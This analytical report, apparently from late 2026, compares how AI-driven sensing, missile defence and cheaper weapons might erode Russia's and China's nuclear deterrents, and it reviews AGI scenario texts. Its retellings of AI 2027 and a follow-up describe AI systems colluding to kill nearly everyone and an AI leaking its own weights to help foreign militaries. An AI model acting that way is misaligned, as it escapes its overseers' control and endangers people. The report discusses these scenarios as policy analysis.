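| China grows from 620 to 1,000 | about four years | 380 | 3.4 years | 4.1 months |

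In the fast case, China would need four years to gain four months. Only measures that take days or months are quick enough to matter. The quickest measure in the table is adding weapons to bombers, which are the easiest launchers to destroy.

The submarine warheads matter more than their number suggests. In the earlier example, an attack destroyed all the silos and 95 percent of the warheads on submarines. Loading the submarine missiles to capacity would leave Russia with about 11 more surviving warheads, enough on their own to exceed the ten-warhead threshold, while extra warheads in silos would add none. China's buildup will also add few surviving warheads if most of it goes into silos and the missiles are still there when the attack lands.

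Russia has not started loading more warheads onto its missiles, and Putin's offer to keep to New START's limits runs until early 2027. The US government rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". If Russia and the United States both load more warheads, Russia would lose some of its gain because the United States would have more weapons to aim at Russian silos and mobile launchers.

### Weapons that go around missile defence

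Russia is also developing two weapons that interceptors in space could not stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The submarine Belgorod can reportedly carry six. Russia launched a second Poseidon submarine in November 2025 and plans at least one more. At six each, three submarines would carry 18 torpedoes, which may have yields of several megatons each. Russia tested Poseidon in October 2025, but Kristensen and colleagues did not think it was operational as of March 2026.

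Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which would let it fly between continents at low altitude. It has failed nearly a dozen tests. One missile sank at sea, and an attempt to recover it killed seven people. Putin said in October 2023 that a test had succeeded. At a suspected launch site north of Moscow, four of nine garages were complete by March 2026.

Poseidon and Burevestnik would help Russia only after it had survived a disarming strike. The first two Poseidon submarines will share one base in Kamchatka, so an attacker could destroy them in port or try to follow them when they leave. The suspected Burevestnik site has fixed launch pads beside a nuclear storage depot that was probably already a target. Poseidon would still give the attacker two or three more submarines to find.

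In July 2021 China tested a different way around missile defence, sending a glider about 40,000 kilometres around the world on a rocket that entered a partial orbit. Such a weapon could approach the United States from an unexpected direction, but it too would have to survive on the ground until launch.

### Who has the AI to keep up

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks China as harder to disarm than Russia, although Russia has about seven times as many warheads. It argues that a deterrent mainly gives a country time. China has its own AI industry, so it could use that time to automate its factories, protect its leaders from AI-generated persuasion and develop new weapons. The new weapons would make an attacker less certain of success, which would give China more time. Russia has "approximately zero" ability to compete in AI, so it could do little with that time. The post predicts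 that Russia's economy and armed forces will become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplies chips and models.

A lag in AI harms the defender more when the attacker is improving faster. Suppose a defender matches every advance by the attacker, but one year late. The delay reduces the number of the defender's warheads that get through by about 13 percent if the leak rate would otherwise halve every five years, and by 75 percent if it would halve every six months. China's position in the fast case therefore depends on staying within a few months of the American companies.

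That became harder in November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government and American AI companies are blocking methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. A new American rule restricts Chinese developers' use of computers in foreign data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says these measures are delaying major models at Z.AI and DeepSeek.

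The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at most half as fast and fall further behind every year.

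Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could partly make up for the missing chips. Release dates are also an imperfect guide to military strength, because the Chinese government could reserve scarce chips for the armed forces, and spotting submarines or planning the movements of missile trucks may not require the newest chatbot. So the evidence from late 2026 weakens the post's case for China but doesn't overturn it.

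The case against Russia also has a gap, because a country can use AI that it could not have developed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish the weights, or numerical parameters, of many of their models. Anyone with suitable chips can download and run these models, and the companies cannot take them back. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. It is not publicly known how much Russia's weapons designers or its General Staff use these models.

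Even a year-old model could help with jobs such as checking software for flaws or designing decoys. Automating a whole defence industry would take far more computing power, and the post's doubts about Russia are stronger there. Borrowed models would also reach Russia late, so anything that slowed the Chinese companies would slow Russia too.

China has a reason to help Russia adapt. If the United States could disarm Russia, or no longer feared it, Washington could aim nearly all its missiles at China. But China might hesitate to give its best systems to a neighbour with thousands of nuclear weapons.

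### Cheaper attack and cheap repairs

Pimpale accepts that a threatened country can build more silos, trucks and submarines, but expects this to work only for a while. If AI makes the attacker's hardware cheaper and the defender has no comparable AI, each new silo may eventually cost more than the weapons needed to defeat it, and the defender would run out of money first.

His example requires a larger saving than the tenfold cut he forecasts, which would reduce the price of a $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile it has to stop. Reaching the $100,000 in his example would take a hundredfold cut. The country building the missiles would also save money if it had some AI. If China cut the price of its missiles to a third while the United States cut interceptor prices tenfold, the United States would still spend three dollars for every dollar China spent.

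Interceptors in orbit have a worse ratio because most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many more for a missile that accelerates faster. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. A constellation of 50,000 could stop about 31 such missiles fired together from one area, far fewer than the 120 silos in China's largest new field. Russia could exploit this weakness with its existing missiles, even if its AI is poor. The cost argument is more persuasive for satellites that look for missile trucks, because one constellation can search for all the trucks.

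Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many effective countermeasures need no advanced AI. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoys, hide launchers in tunnels or drive its trucks faster. Winter-Levy says defenders don't necessarily have to be at the technological frontier, while an attacker has to be almost certain of finding everything.

The value of decoys depends on how well AI can recognise them. Suppose a dummy truck costs $500,000 and an attacker fires eight warheads, at $1 million each, at every truck it finds. Each dummy then makes the attacker waste $8 million, or 16 times the dummy's price. If AI makes the warheads ten times cheaper, the attacker still wastes $800,000 per dummy, which is more than the defender spent. But if software also recognises 80 percent of the dummies, the average waste falls to $160,000 per dummy, about a third of what the defender paid, and the dummies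 are no longer worth building.

Pimpale also suggests that a country falling behind could try to narrow the AI gap by disrupting the leader's supply chain, corrupting its training data or sabotaging its training runs. It would have to act before the leader had trained its best systems, and the most extreme measures, such as bombing data centres, would probably start a war. A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing used for weapons research, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leader to sign one.

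Simple fixes can also take years. China began tunnelling beside the Yumen silo field in early 2025, and by March 2026 it had built two entrances but still had considerable work left. Russia has still not finished the garages for some of its missile trucks, work that requires no AI. Netting and faster driving take much less time to adopt, but Winter-Levy warns that the trucks will have more accidents at higher speeds.

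## How AGI scenarios describe the nuclear rival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that does it far better. Since 2024, several widely read texts have described how a country with either might overcome a rival's nuclear forces. Most treat China as the competitor in AI, but the nuclear force they describe could be that of almost any nuclear-armed country.

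*The Free World Must Prevail* is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It presents China as the AI competitor throughout and mentions Vladimir Putin only once, in a sentence about the war in Eastern Europe. Aschenbrenner names neither China nor Russia when he discusses nuclear weapons. He writes that superintelligence could "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons. Robot factories might also make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

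*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional account of a race between an American AI company and a Chinese one. In August 2027, American officials begin asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and diplomats wonder whether America and China could then avoid nuclear war. In the darker of the story's two endings, an AI system promises the US military new weapons in 2028. These might include underwater drones that follow enemy missile submarines and wait to attack them all at once.

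*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It separates AI weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact from those that would give one state a "strategic monopoly". Its examples of the latter are a "transparent ocean", a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation. That passage names no target, but the paper's diagram of how an American superintelligence project could end shows China as the only rival.

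Among the texts of 2026, Pimpale's June article and the longer analysis behind it go furthest into the nuclear forces themselves.

| Text | Nuclear rival | Weapons mentioned | How the attacker neutralises them | Date | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | an unnamed "adversary" | submarines, mobile launchers, missiles in flight | sensors, tiny drones, interceptors | AGI around 2027, no date for a strike | China is the AI rival |
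| *AI 2027* | China | submarines, ICBMs | underwater drones, interceptors | 2028 to 2029 | Russia protests from the sidelines |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | unnamed | submarines, mobile launchers, missiles in flight | better detection, missile defence | none | China is the AI rival |
| Pimpale | Russia or China | silos, mobile launchers, submarines | cheaper satellites, weapons and interceptors | mid-2030s | Russia is only a target |

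The common claim that these scenarios assume one generic deterrent is mostly right. It fits Aschenbrenner's chapter and *Superintelligence Strategy* well. *AI 2027* names China but includes few of the real country's nuclear features.

### A Chinese rival with a Russian weakness

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the United States might need a few thousand underwater drones to "neutralize a second-strike". But sinking all six of China's missile submarines would remove at most 72 of the 481 Chinese warheads that can reach the continental United States, or 15 percent. Russia has 39 percent of its deployed warheads on submarines, so the same drones would do much more damage to its arsenal.

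Whether a few thousand drones would be enough also depends on where the submarines are. The story's figure is far more than would be needed to follow all six Chinese boats from port, but far too few to search a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. On the figures given earlier, following one boat through a two-month patrol takes at least five drones in succession, or about 30 for all six boats, while searching the bastion would take about 30,000.

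None of the three earlier texts includes silos among its targets, although China has expanded its silos more than any other part of its nuclear forces. The omission may reflect an assumption that attacking silos requires no new technology, because an attacker already knows where they are. That is reasonable for Russia's 126 silos, but attacking China's 368 would use up more than half of the warheads on American ballistic missiles, and superintelligence would not by itself supply more.

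None of the three discusses whether the rival's warheads are on its missiles when the attack comes. This hardly matters for Russia, but it determines whether China has about 34 ready warheads or 620.

*AI 2027* never tests the nuclear forces it describes. By 2029 the United States and China both have new interceptors, but also missiles that are harder to intercept. In the darker ending, the two countries' AI systems make peace with each other and later kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the few survivors, including sailors on submarines. In the happier ending, a bloodless coup topples China's government and "similar events play out in other countries". Russia, "lagging far behind in AI", hints at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028, but the scenario never explains what these are.

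### The exceptions

A few accounts give Russia a role of its own. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, either Xi Jinping or Putin might respond to an American lead in AI by threatening sabotage, although Putin "has little chance of obtaining the technology first". Russia's nuclear arsenal plays no separate part in the argument.

Pimpale distinguishes more clearly between Russia and China. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike, because both have leading AI industries, large defence budgets, access to advanced chips and nuclear arsenals. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so he considers it only as a potential target. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear state without a comparable AI industry could not strengthen its deterrent fast enough.

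AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, describes another way that countries without strong AI could obtain it. An American AI system arranges for its own weights to leak in November 2027, so any government with enough computers can run it. It then offers to help several dozen governments catch up with the United States militarily. A real leak like this would help Russia more than China, because Russia is further behind in AI. The plot up to that point is about companies and stolen models, not missiles or submarines. The project keeps the year 2027 from the original story but thinks similar events could happen in 2030 or 2035.

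Pimpale also notes that alliances such as NATO may force an attacker to neutralise several arsenals at once, a difficulty that scenarios with only one rival leave out. Russia and China have no such treaty with each other, but the United States would face a similar problem. A perfect strike on China would leave Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads untouched, so it would not produce the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of disarming each country, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of disarming both would be 81 percent.

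### Why authors use one rival

AGI scenarios are mainly about who builds superintelligence first, and Russia is not in that race. In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China has 10 percent. The plot needs a competitor close enough behind to frighten the American government, and only China is that close. The number of Russian warheads does not affect that part of the plot.

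The Cold War analogy encourages the same choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* has a diagram that sets US-Soviet nuclear deterrence beside US-Chinese AI deterrence. Goldstein and Salib begin their essay with the same switch from the Soviet Union to China, although Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal.

These scenarios also assume technology so powerful that the details of the target don't matter. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years beat Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

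The Gulf War is a poor guide to nuclear forces, though, because a nuclear force can lose nearly all its weapons and still deter, whereas an army that has lost most of its tanks is beaten. Aschenbrenner also cites the interception by Israel and its allies of "99%" of about 300 Iranian missiles, but this example has the same weakness. If ten warheads must get through to deter an attacker, a defence that good would defeat even a fully readied Chinese force, but not Russia's.

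The writers' expertise probably plays a part as well. Kokotajlo worked on safety at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a specialist forecaster. Hendrycks is an AI researcher, while Schmidt and Wang ran technology companies. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* does cite Geist's book on AI and deterrence and thank Iskander Rehman, a scholar of military strategy. But in the interview discussed earlier, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani urged AI experts and nuclear experts to start talking to each other.

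Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* is harsher, complaining that the story casts every nation except the United States and China as "background extras" and calling this "a Bay Area bubble view". The reviewer also finds very little work on how AGI would affect the strategic balance in particular regions, such as Eastern Europe or South Asia, so an author who wanted to treat Russia separately would have had few studies to draw on.

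The same review objects that the American leaders in *AI 2027* are "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China, and that the president assumes he could probably make a deal before any war went nuclear. The reviewer thinks real governments would be frightened, because a rival that fears losing its deterrent may act while it still has one. This objection is persuasive, and it also applies to Russia, which would have the same fear but more warheads and less hope of catching up in AI.

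### The case for ignoring the difference

The best argument for treating Russia and China as a single rival is that a sudden leap to superintelligence might make the differences between their nuclear forces too small to matter. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

In the halving model used earlier, if the leak rate halves every five years, a fully readied Chinese force erodes about eight years before Russia's, and one at peacetime readiness about 29 years before. By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, AI researchers are speeding up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold. If military technology sped up by the same factor, the first gap would shrink to about eight weeks, which few governments could use, and the second to about seven months.

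Mass production would have a similar effect. At 1,000 interceptors for each long-range missile, the United States would need about 500,000 against Russia and 380,000 against China. Factories that could make 380,000 would soon make 500,000. An attacker that feared retaliation from both countries might also wait until it could disarm both, in which case being able to disarm one sooner would matter little.

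There is also a case for leaving out details that nobody can forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, when AI begins to speed up its own development. A scenario that gives exact results for Russian trucks and Chinese silos in 2028 could look more reliable than it is.

### What would still have to be built

The defence works only if AI speeds up building and launching hardware almost as much as it speeds up design. Suppose a new satellite constellation normally takes two years to design and four to build and launch. If AI made every stage 50 times faster, the constellation would be ready in about six weeks. If AI made design 50 times faster but building and launching only twice as fast, it would take just over two years.

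All three earlier texts contain a version of this point. Hendrycks and colleagues write that even if superintelligence supplied the plans for a complete missile defence, how fast a country could build it might depend on its existing industry. Aschenbrenner mentions "the many frictions that could slow things down". In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, superhuman AI designs new robots in early 2028, but "the bottleneck is physical" because someone still has to buy, assemble and transport the equipment.

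*AI 2027* estimates that a self-sufficient robot economy would double in size about once a year, and somewhat faster while it could trade with the human economy. If the attacker's sensors and weapons also doubled once a year, and each doubling halved the leak rate, then by a rough estimate a fully readied Chinese force would erode about 18 months before Russia's. At peacetime readiness, the gap would be almost six years. The gap for a readied China would be eight weeks if military power grew as fast as AI research instead of as fast as the factories.

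Underwater drones would face less delay than satellites or missile defences. In *AI 2027*, factories are projected to make a million robots a month by mid-2028, so a few thousand underwater drones would be a small order. Satellites also need rockets, and missile defences need realistic tests. The first weapons to arrive might therefore be those that threaten submarines, which would hurt Russia more than China. The means of tracking missile trucks might come later.

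The sudden leap is in dispute. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that AI able to do all of a leading company's coding would make AI research five times faster. Inference Magazine's reviewer estimates a gain of between 20 percent and threefold, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Even if the higher figure were right, hardware would still have to be built.

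A slower change would also give the rival time to react. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats China as the rival and predicts that it would notice an American leap in AI that took months or years. An unexpected breakthrough could still surprise it. A few months' notice would give China ample time to fit its stored warheads to missiles.

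## Which deterrent would erode first

No published work gives separate dates for when the Russian and Chinese deterrents would erode. A few papers give dates for nuclear deterrence in general, and their assumptions give some idea of which country would be vulnerable first.

### The published dates

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He assumes that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace, that by then it can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming, and that either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. He estimates that the leader would become capable of a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a "sufficient" AI lead. That would be between 2034 and 2037 if the lead began in 2032, or between 2040 and 2043 if it began in 2038.

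The AI may arrive sooner than Pimpale assumes. He expected models to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hardware would take longer, with Pimpale allowing at least a year or two for new satellites. He thinks an attacker with good enough AI could develop the ability to find submarines in two to four years. He expects building a new submarine to take five to seven years even with very advanced AI, so the defender could not replace its boats in time.

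Pimpale doesn't say how large a lead in AI the United States would need. He puts its current lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished its satellites and interceptors, and could use it to design countermeasures. The estimate of two to five years fits Russia better, because Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to rely on open models "several years behind the frontier". On his assumptions, that period could begin for Russia while China was still keeping up.

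*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, so that by 2040 it has made a century of progress at the old rate. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not predict dates. Its example concerns the United States' Columbia-class submarines, but it also names Russia among the countries whose deterrents depend on hidden submarines. It does not name China, which keeps a much smaller share of its warheads at sea.

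In a 2025 study, Stefanick expects missile submarines to stay reliable for another 20 years. If progress became ten times faster in 2030, the last 15 years' worth would take only 18 months. But faster progress would also improve the sensors that defenders install in their own waters.

*AI 2027* has much earlier dates, 2028 and 2029, but it is fiction and depends on a sudden leap in AI. Winter-Levy gives no date in the 80,000 Hours interview. He argues that even after an overnight breakthrough, a government would have to test the technology, rewrite its doctrine and persuade its leaders to act, and he says how long that would take is unknowable.

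### Five pathways and two alert levels

Which deterrent erodes first depends on which capabilities improve and when the attack comes. In a surprise peacetime attack, most missile trucks and submarines are at their bases, and China has only about 34 warheads on missiles. After weeks of crisis, the trucks have dispersed, the submarines have sailed and China has mounted its warheads on missiles. The table shows which country's deterrent each development would probably defeat first.

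| Development | Surprise attack in peacetime | Attack after weeks of crisis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous tracking of missile trucks | China, but tracking adds little | China | medium |
| Transparent seas | Russia | neither, though Russia loses more | medium |
| Disrupted warning or command | Russia | China | low |
| Thin missile defence | China | China | high |
| Sudden leap on all fronts | China | China, by a short time | low |

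Tracking missile trucks matters only once they have left their garrisons. It then hurts China more than Russia, because China has few submarine warheads to rely on instead. Confidence in this judgment is only medium, because China's terrain and traffic might make its trucks harder to follow than Russia's.

If submarines could be reliably found at sea, Russia would lose its best protection against a surprise attack. China's deterrent depends much less on submarines. After weeks of crisis, Russia would also have hundreds of warheads on dispersed missile trucks, so finding its submarines would not be enough on its own to disarm it.

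The order reverses when an attacker disrupts warning or command. In peacetime, only Russia has many armed missiles that it could save by launching quickly. After a long crisis, China has them too, but it has no publicly known equivalent of Russia's reserve command posts. Confidence is low because both countries keep these networks secret. According to Pimpale, slowing a launch depends less on AI than any other part of a disarming strike, so much of this vulnerability may already exist.

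A thin missile defence would matter more against China than against Russia. China would have fewer surviving warheads at either alert level, unless its warheads are several times as likely to survive as Russia's.

A sudden leap in AI would probably defeat China's deterrent first because China has fewer warheads and keeps most of them in storage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks Russia's deterrent as the more vulnerable because it considers years of competition in AI. Both rankings could be right, since China would be more vulnerable in the first months after a leap, and Russia would be more vulnerable later if China survived long enough to adapt.

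### A worked example for 2027, 2030 and 2035

The survival rates below are illustrative, because nobody knows how well either force would survive in 2035. They show how the two countries' forces and alert levels combine.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian warheads in silos | 334 | 334 | 334 |
| Russian warheads on trucks | 558 | 594 | 594 |
| Russian warheads on submarines | 704 | 704 | 704 |
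| Chinese warheads in silos | 221 | 356 | 535 |
| Chinese warheads on trucks | 188 | 303 | 455 |
| Chinese warheads on submarines | 72 | 116 | 174 |
| Silo missiles that survive | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Trucks in the field that survive | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Russian submarines at sea that survive | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Chinese submarines at sea that survive | 50% | 30% | 10% |

For the 2027 forces, the example uses the 2026 counts from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). Russia's forces change little because the example assumes Russia keeps to New START's limits. In the example, Russia has replaced its last single-warhead mobile missiles with Yars by 2030, as Kristensen and colleagues expect, and has all 12 planned Borei submarines by 2035, 11 of them armed.

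The example assumes that China reaches the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 warheads in 2030 and its abandoned forecast of 1,500 in 2035, with the same mix of weapons as today. This assumption is favorable to China because it implies 659 ICBM warheads in 2030 and 990 in 2035, while Kristensen and colleagues expect about 600 in total if every new silo receives a single-warhead missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that China has so far produced only about half the warheads its new silo missiles will eventually need.

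In the surprise attack, a tenth of each country's missile trucks are in the field and two Russian submarines are at sea. China has 34 ready warheads, 12 on one submarine at sea and 22 on missile trucks, most of them in garrison. The attack destroys every truck and submarine at its base. In the crisis, all the trucks and armed submarines have left their bases, and China has fitted all its warheads to missiles. In both scenarios, neither country launches before the attack lands, four in five surviving missiles work, and there is no missile defence.

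A surprise attack on Russia in 2030 would leave it with about 7 warheads in silos, 30 on trucks and 90 on submarines. Four-fifths of that total is about 101.

| Average number of warheads launched after the attack | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, surprise attack | 139 | 101 | 38 |
| China, surprise attack | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| China, surprise attack, with all its warheads fitted | 24 | 22 | 10 |
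| Russia, after weeks of crisis | 875 | 637 | 219 |
| China, after weeks of crisis | 156 | 155 | 55 |

With a threshold of ten warheads, China has already passed its erosion date for a surprise attack by 2027. On high alert, neither country reaches its date by 2035. If the declines between 2030 and 2035 continued, a surprised Russia and an alerted China would both fall below ten warheads in the early 2040s, and an alerted Russia would follow around 2050.

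Between 2027 and 2030, the growth of China's arsenal almost exactly offsets the attacker's progress in the crisis case. It doesn't help China in a surprise attack, because the new warheads are in storage. After 2030 the attacker improves faster, and the number of surviving Chinese warheads falls by almost two-thirds, even with another 500 in the arsenal.

Russia's position in 2035 is less safe than its average of 38 surviving warheads suggests. Most of them come from two submarines, and the attacker has a 49 percent chance of sinking both, which would leave an average of seven warheads from the trucks and silos. An attacker willing to accept even odds might consider Russia's peacetime deterrent gone by 2035. To be 99 percent sure of sinking both submarines, the attacker would need about a 99.5 percent chance of sinking each one.

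### What changes the result most

China's alert level matters more than any other factor in the example. A surprise attack in 2030 leaves China with four warheads it can launch. Keeping every warhead on a missile raises that to 22, and also dispersing the trucks and submarines raises it to 155, roughly forty times the original number. For Russia, moving from peacetime to high alert multiplies the number by about six.

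Expanding its arsenal from 620 warheads to 1,000 would raise China's total of surviving warheads after a crisis in 2030 from 96 to 155. An attacker could cancel that gain by halving the share of Chinese missile trucks that survive. Halving the survival rate of Chinese submarines would lower the total only to 141.

The Pentagon expects China to keep many of its warheads "deployed at higher readiness levels" by 2030, according to Kristensen and colleagues. If China went further and kept all its warheads fitted to missiles, its deterrent against a surprise attack would erode in about 2035 instead of before 2027. No other change considered here would delay erosion so long for either country with so little new hardware.

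In peacetime, the number of Russian warheads that would survive a surprise attack depends most on how many submarines are at sea. In 2030, the number of surviving warheads would fall from 101 to 29 with no submarines at sea and rise to 172 with four. By 2035, with none at sea, Russia could have nearly 1,800 deployed warheads and still be vulnerable to a surprise attack, because only about seven would survive, which is below the threshold.

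A one-in-ten chance of launching its silo missiles on warning, before the attack landed, would also raise Russia's average in 2030 from 101 to 127. China would gain nothing from this in a surprise attack.

Missile defence would make a large difference once it could stop a few dozen warheads. Pimpale puts the accuracy of today's 44 American interceptors at 55 percent, instead of the 30 percent used earlier. Fired in pairs, they would stop about 18 warheads. Russia in peacetime and China in a crisis would each still get at least ten warheads through in 2035. A defence that could stop 50 would reduce those numbers to zero for Russia and five for China, but an alerted Russia would still get about 169 through.

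Pimpale considers missile defence essential because even a well-executed attack would probably miss some weapons. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. On the figures above, an attacker that could choose when to strike would need far fewer to erode either deterrent, if the interceptors could reach the missiles in time. If Russia were on alert in 2035, the attacker would have to stop more than 200 warheads.

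### An attacker with two rivals

The United States would be free from the threat of Russian and Chinese nuclear retaliation only after both deterrents had eroded. In the worked example, China's peacetime deterrent has eroded before 2027 but Russia's lasts until the early 2040s, about 15 years later.

Striking one country first would make the other harder to disarm. Russia would almost certainly raise its alert level after an attack on China, which in 2030 would increase the number of warheads it could launch from 101 to 637. An attack on Russia would give China a reason to mount warheads on its missiles and send out its missile trucks. If it had time to finish, the number of warheads it could launch would rise from 4 to 155.

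To avoid this, the attacker would have to strike both countries at once, which would strain its supply of warheads. Attacking the silos in both would leave 382 of the 1,370 warheads on American missiles for all other targets. In a 2006 study that Pimpale recounts, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a disarming strike on Russia at low alert would take 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. Russia had more silos then, and more accurate weapons might lower the number today. But the targets also included airfields, truck garrisons and other military sites, and an attacker would now have to hit such sites in two countries.

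Having two possible attackers could also delay retaliation. Pimpale notes that a country hit by missiles from submarines might not immediately know who had fired them, and that striking back at the wrong country would provoke another attack. He expects the delay to be a few minutes at most. If one country were far ahead in AI, the victim would probably assume that country was responsible, since no other could expect to survive the retaliation.

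The two-rival problem protects China only if American leaders fear that Russia would join or take advantage of a US-China war. An American president who was confident that Moscow would stay out might be able to coerce China over Taiwan once China's own deterrent had eroded, even if Russia's had not. Russia could make that confidence harder to justify by raising its alert level whenever the United States and China were close to war.

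If China took the lead in AI, it could threaten Russia's deterrent before the United States did. Pimpale considers such a lead possible, and thinks a longer race would favour China because of its industrial strength. But China would need many more warheads. Aiming two at each Russian silo would use 252 of the 620 it has today, or about 41 percent, and it would also have to keep enough in reserve to deter the United States.

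### Acting on the belief before the capability exists

Governments may respond years before their deterrent erodes. Pimpale expects satellite and interceptor programmes to affect policy before they are complete. A country that feared for its deterrent might build more weapons, shorten the time its leaders have to decide, rely more on launch on warning, threaten the satellites, or attack the companies and chip factories behind its rival's AI.

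Some of these reactions would delay the erosion. In the worked example, China could gain about eight years if it believed it was vulnerable to a surprise attack and kept all its warheads on missiles. Russia could gain time by keeping more submarines at sea. A forecast of erosion in 2030 might therefore prove wrong if both governments believed it and responded in these ways.

The same measures would make an accidental war more likely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says countries might send fewer radio messages to avoid interception, or give lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, in case an attacker cuts off the leaders. China would give up more than Russia by making such changes, because it keeps its warheads under tight central control.

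Pruet and colleagues describe a simple game between a country that leads in AI and one that is permanently behind. If the benefits of AI come gradually, the weaker country loses by attacking and can wait. If AI could quickly produce a decisive advantage, the weaker country has a stronger reason to sabotage its rival's AI first. But important research may happen out of sight inside a data centre, so the weaker country may not be able to tell which situation it is in.

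Russia fits the description of a permanently weaker country better than China does, so it might act against American AI first, even if its deterrent would erode last.
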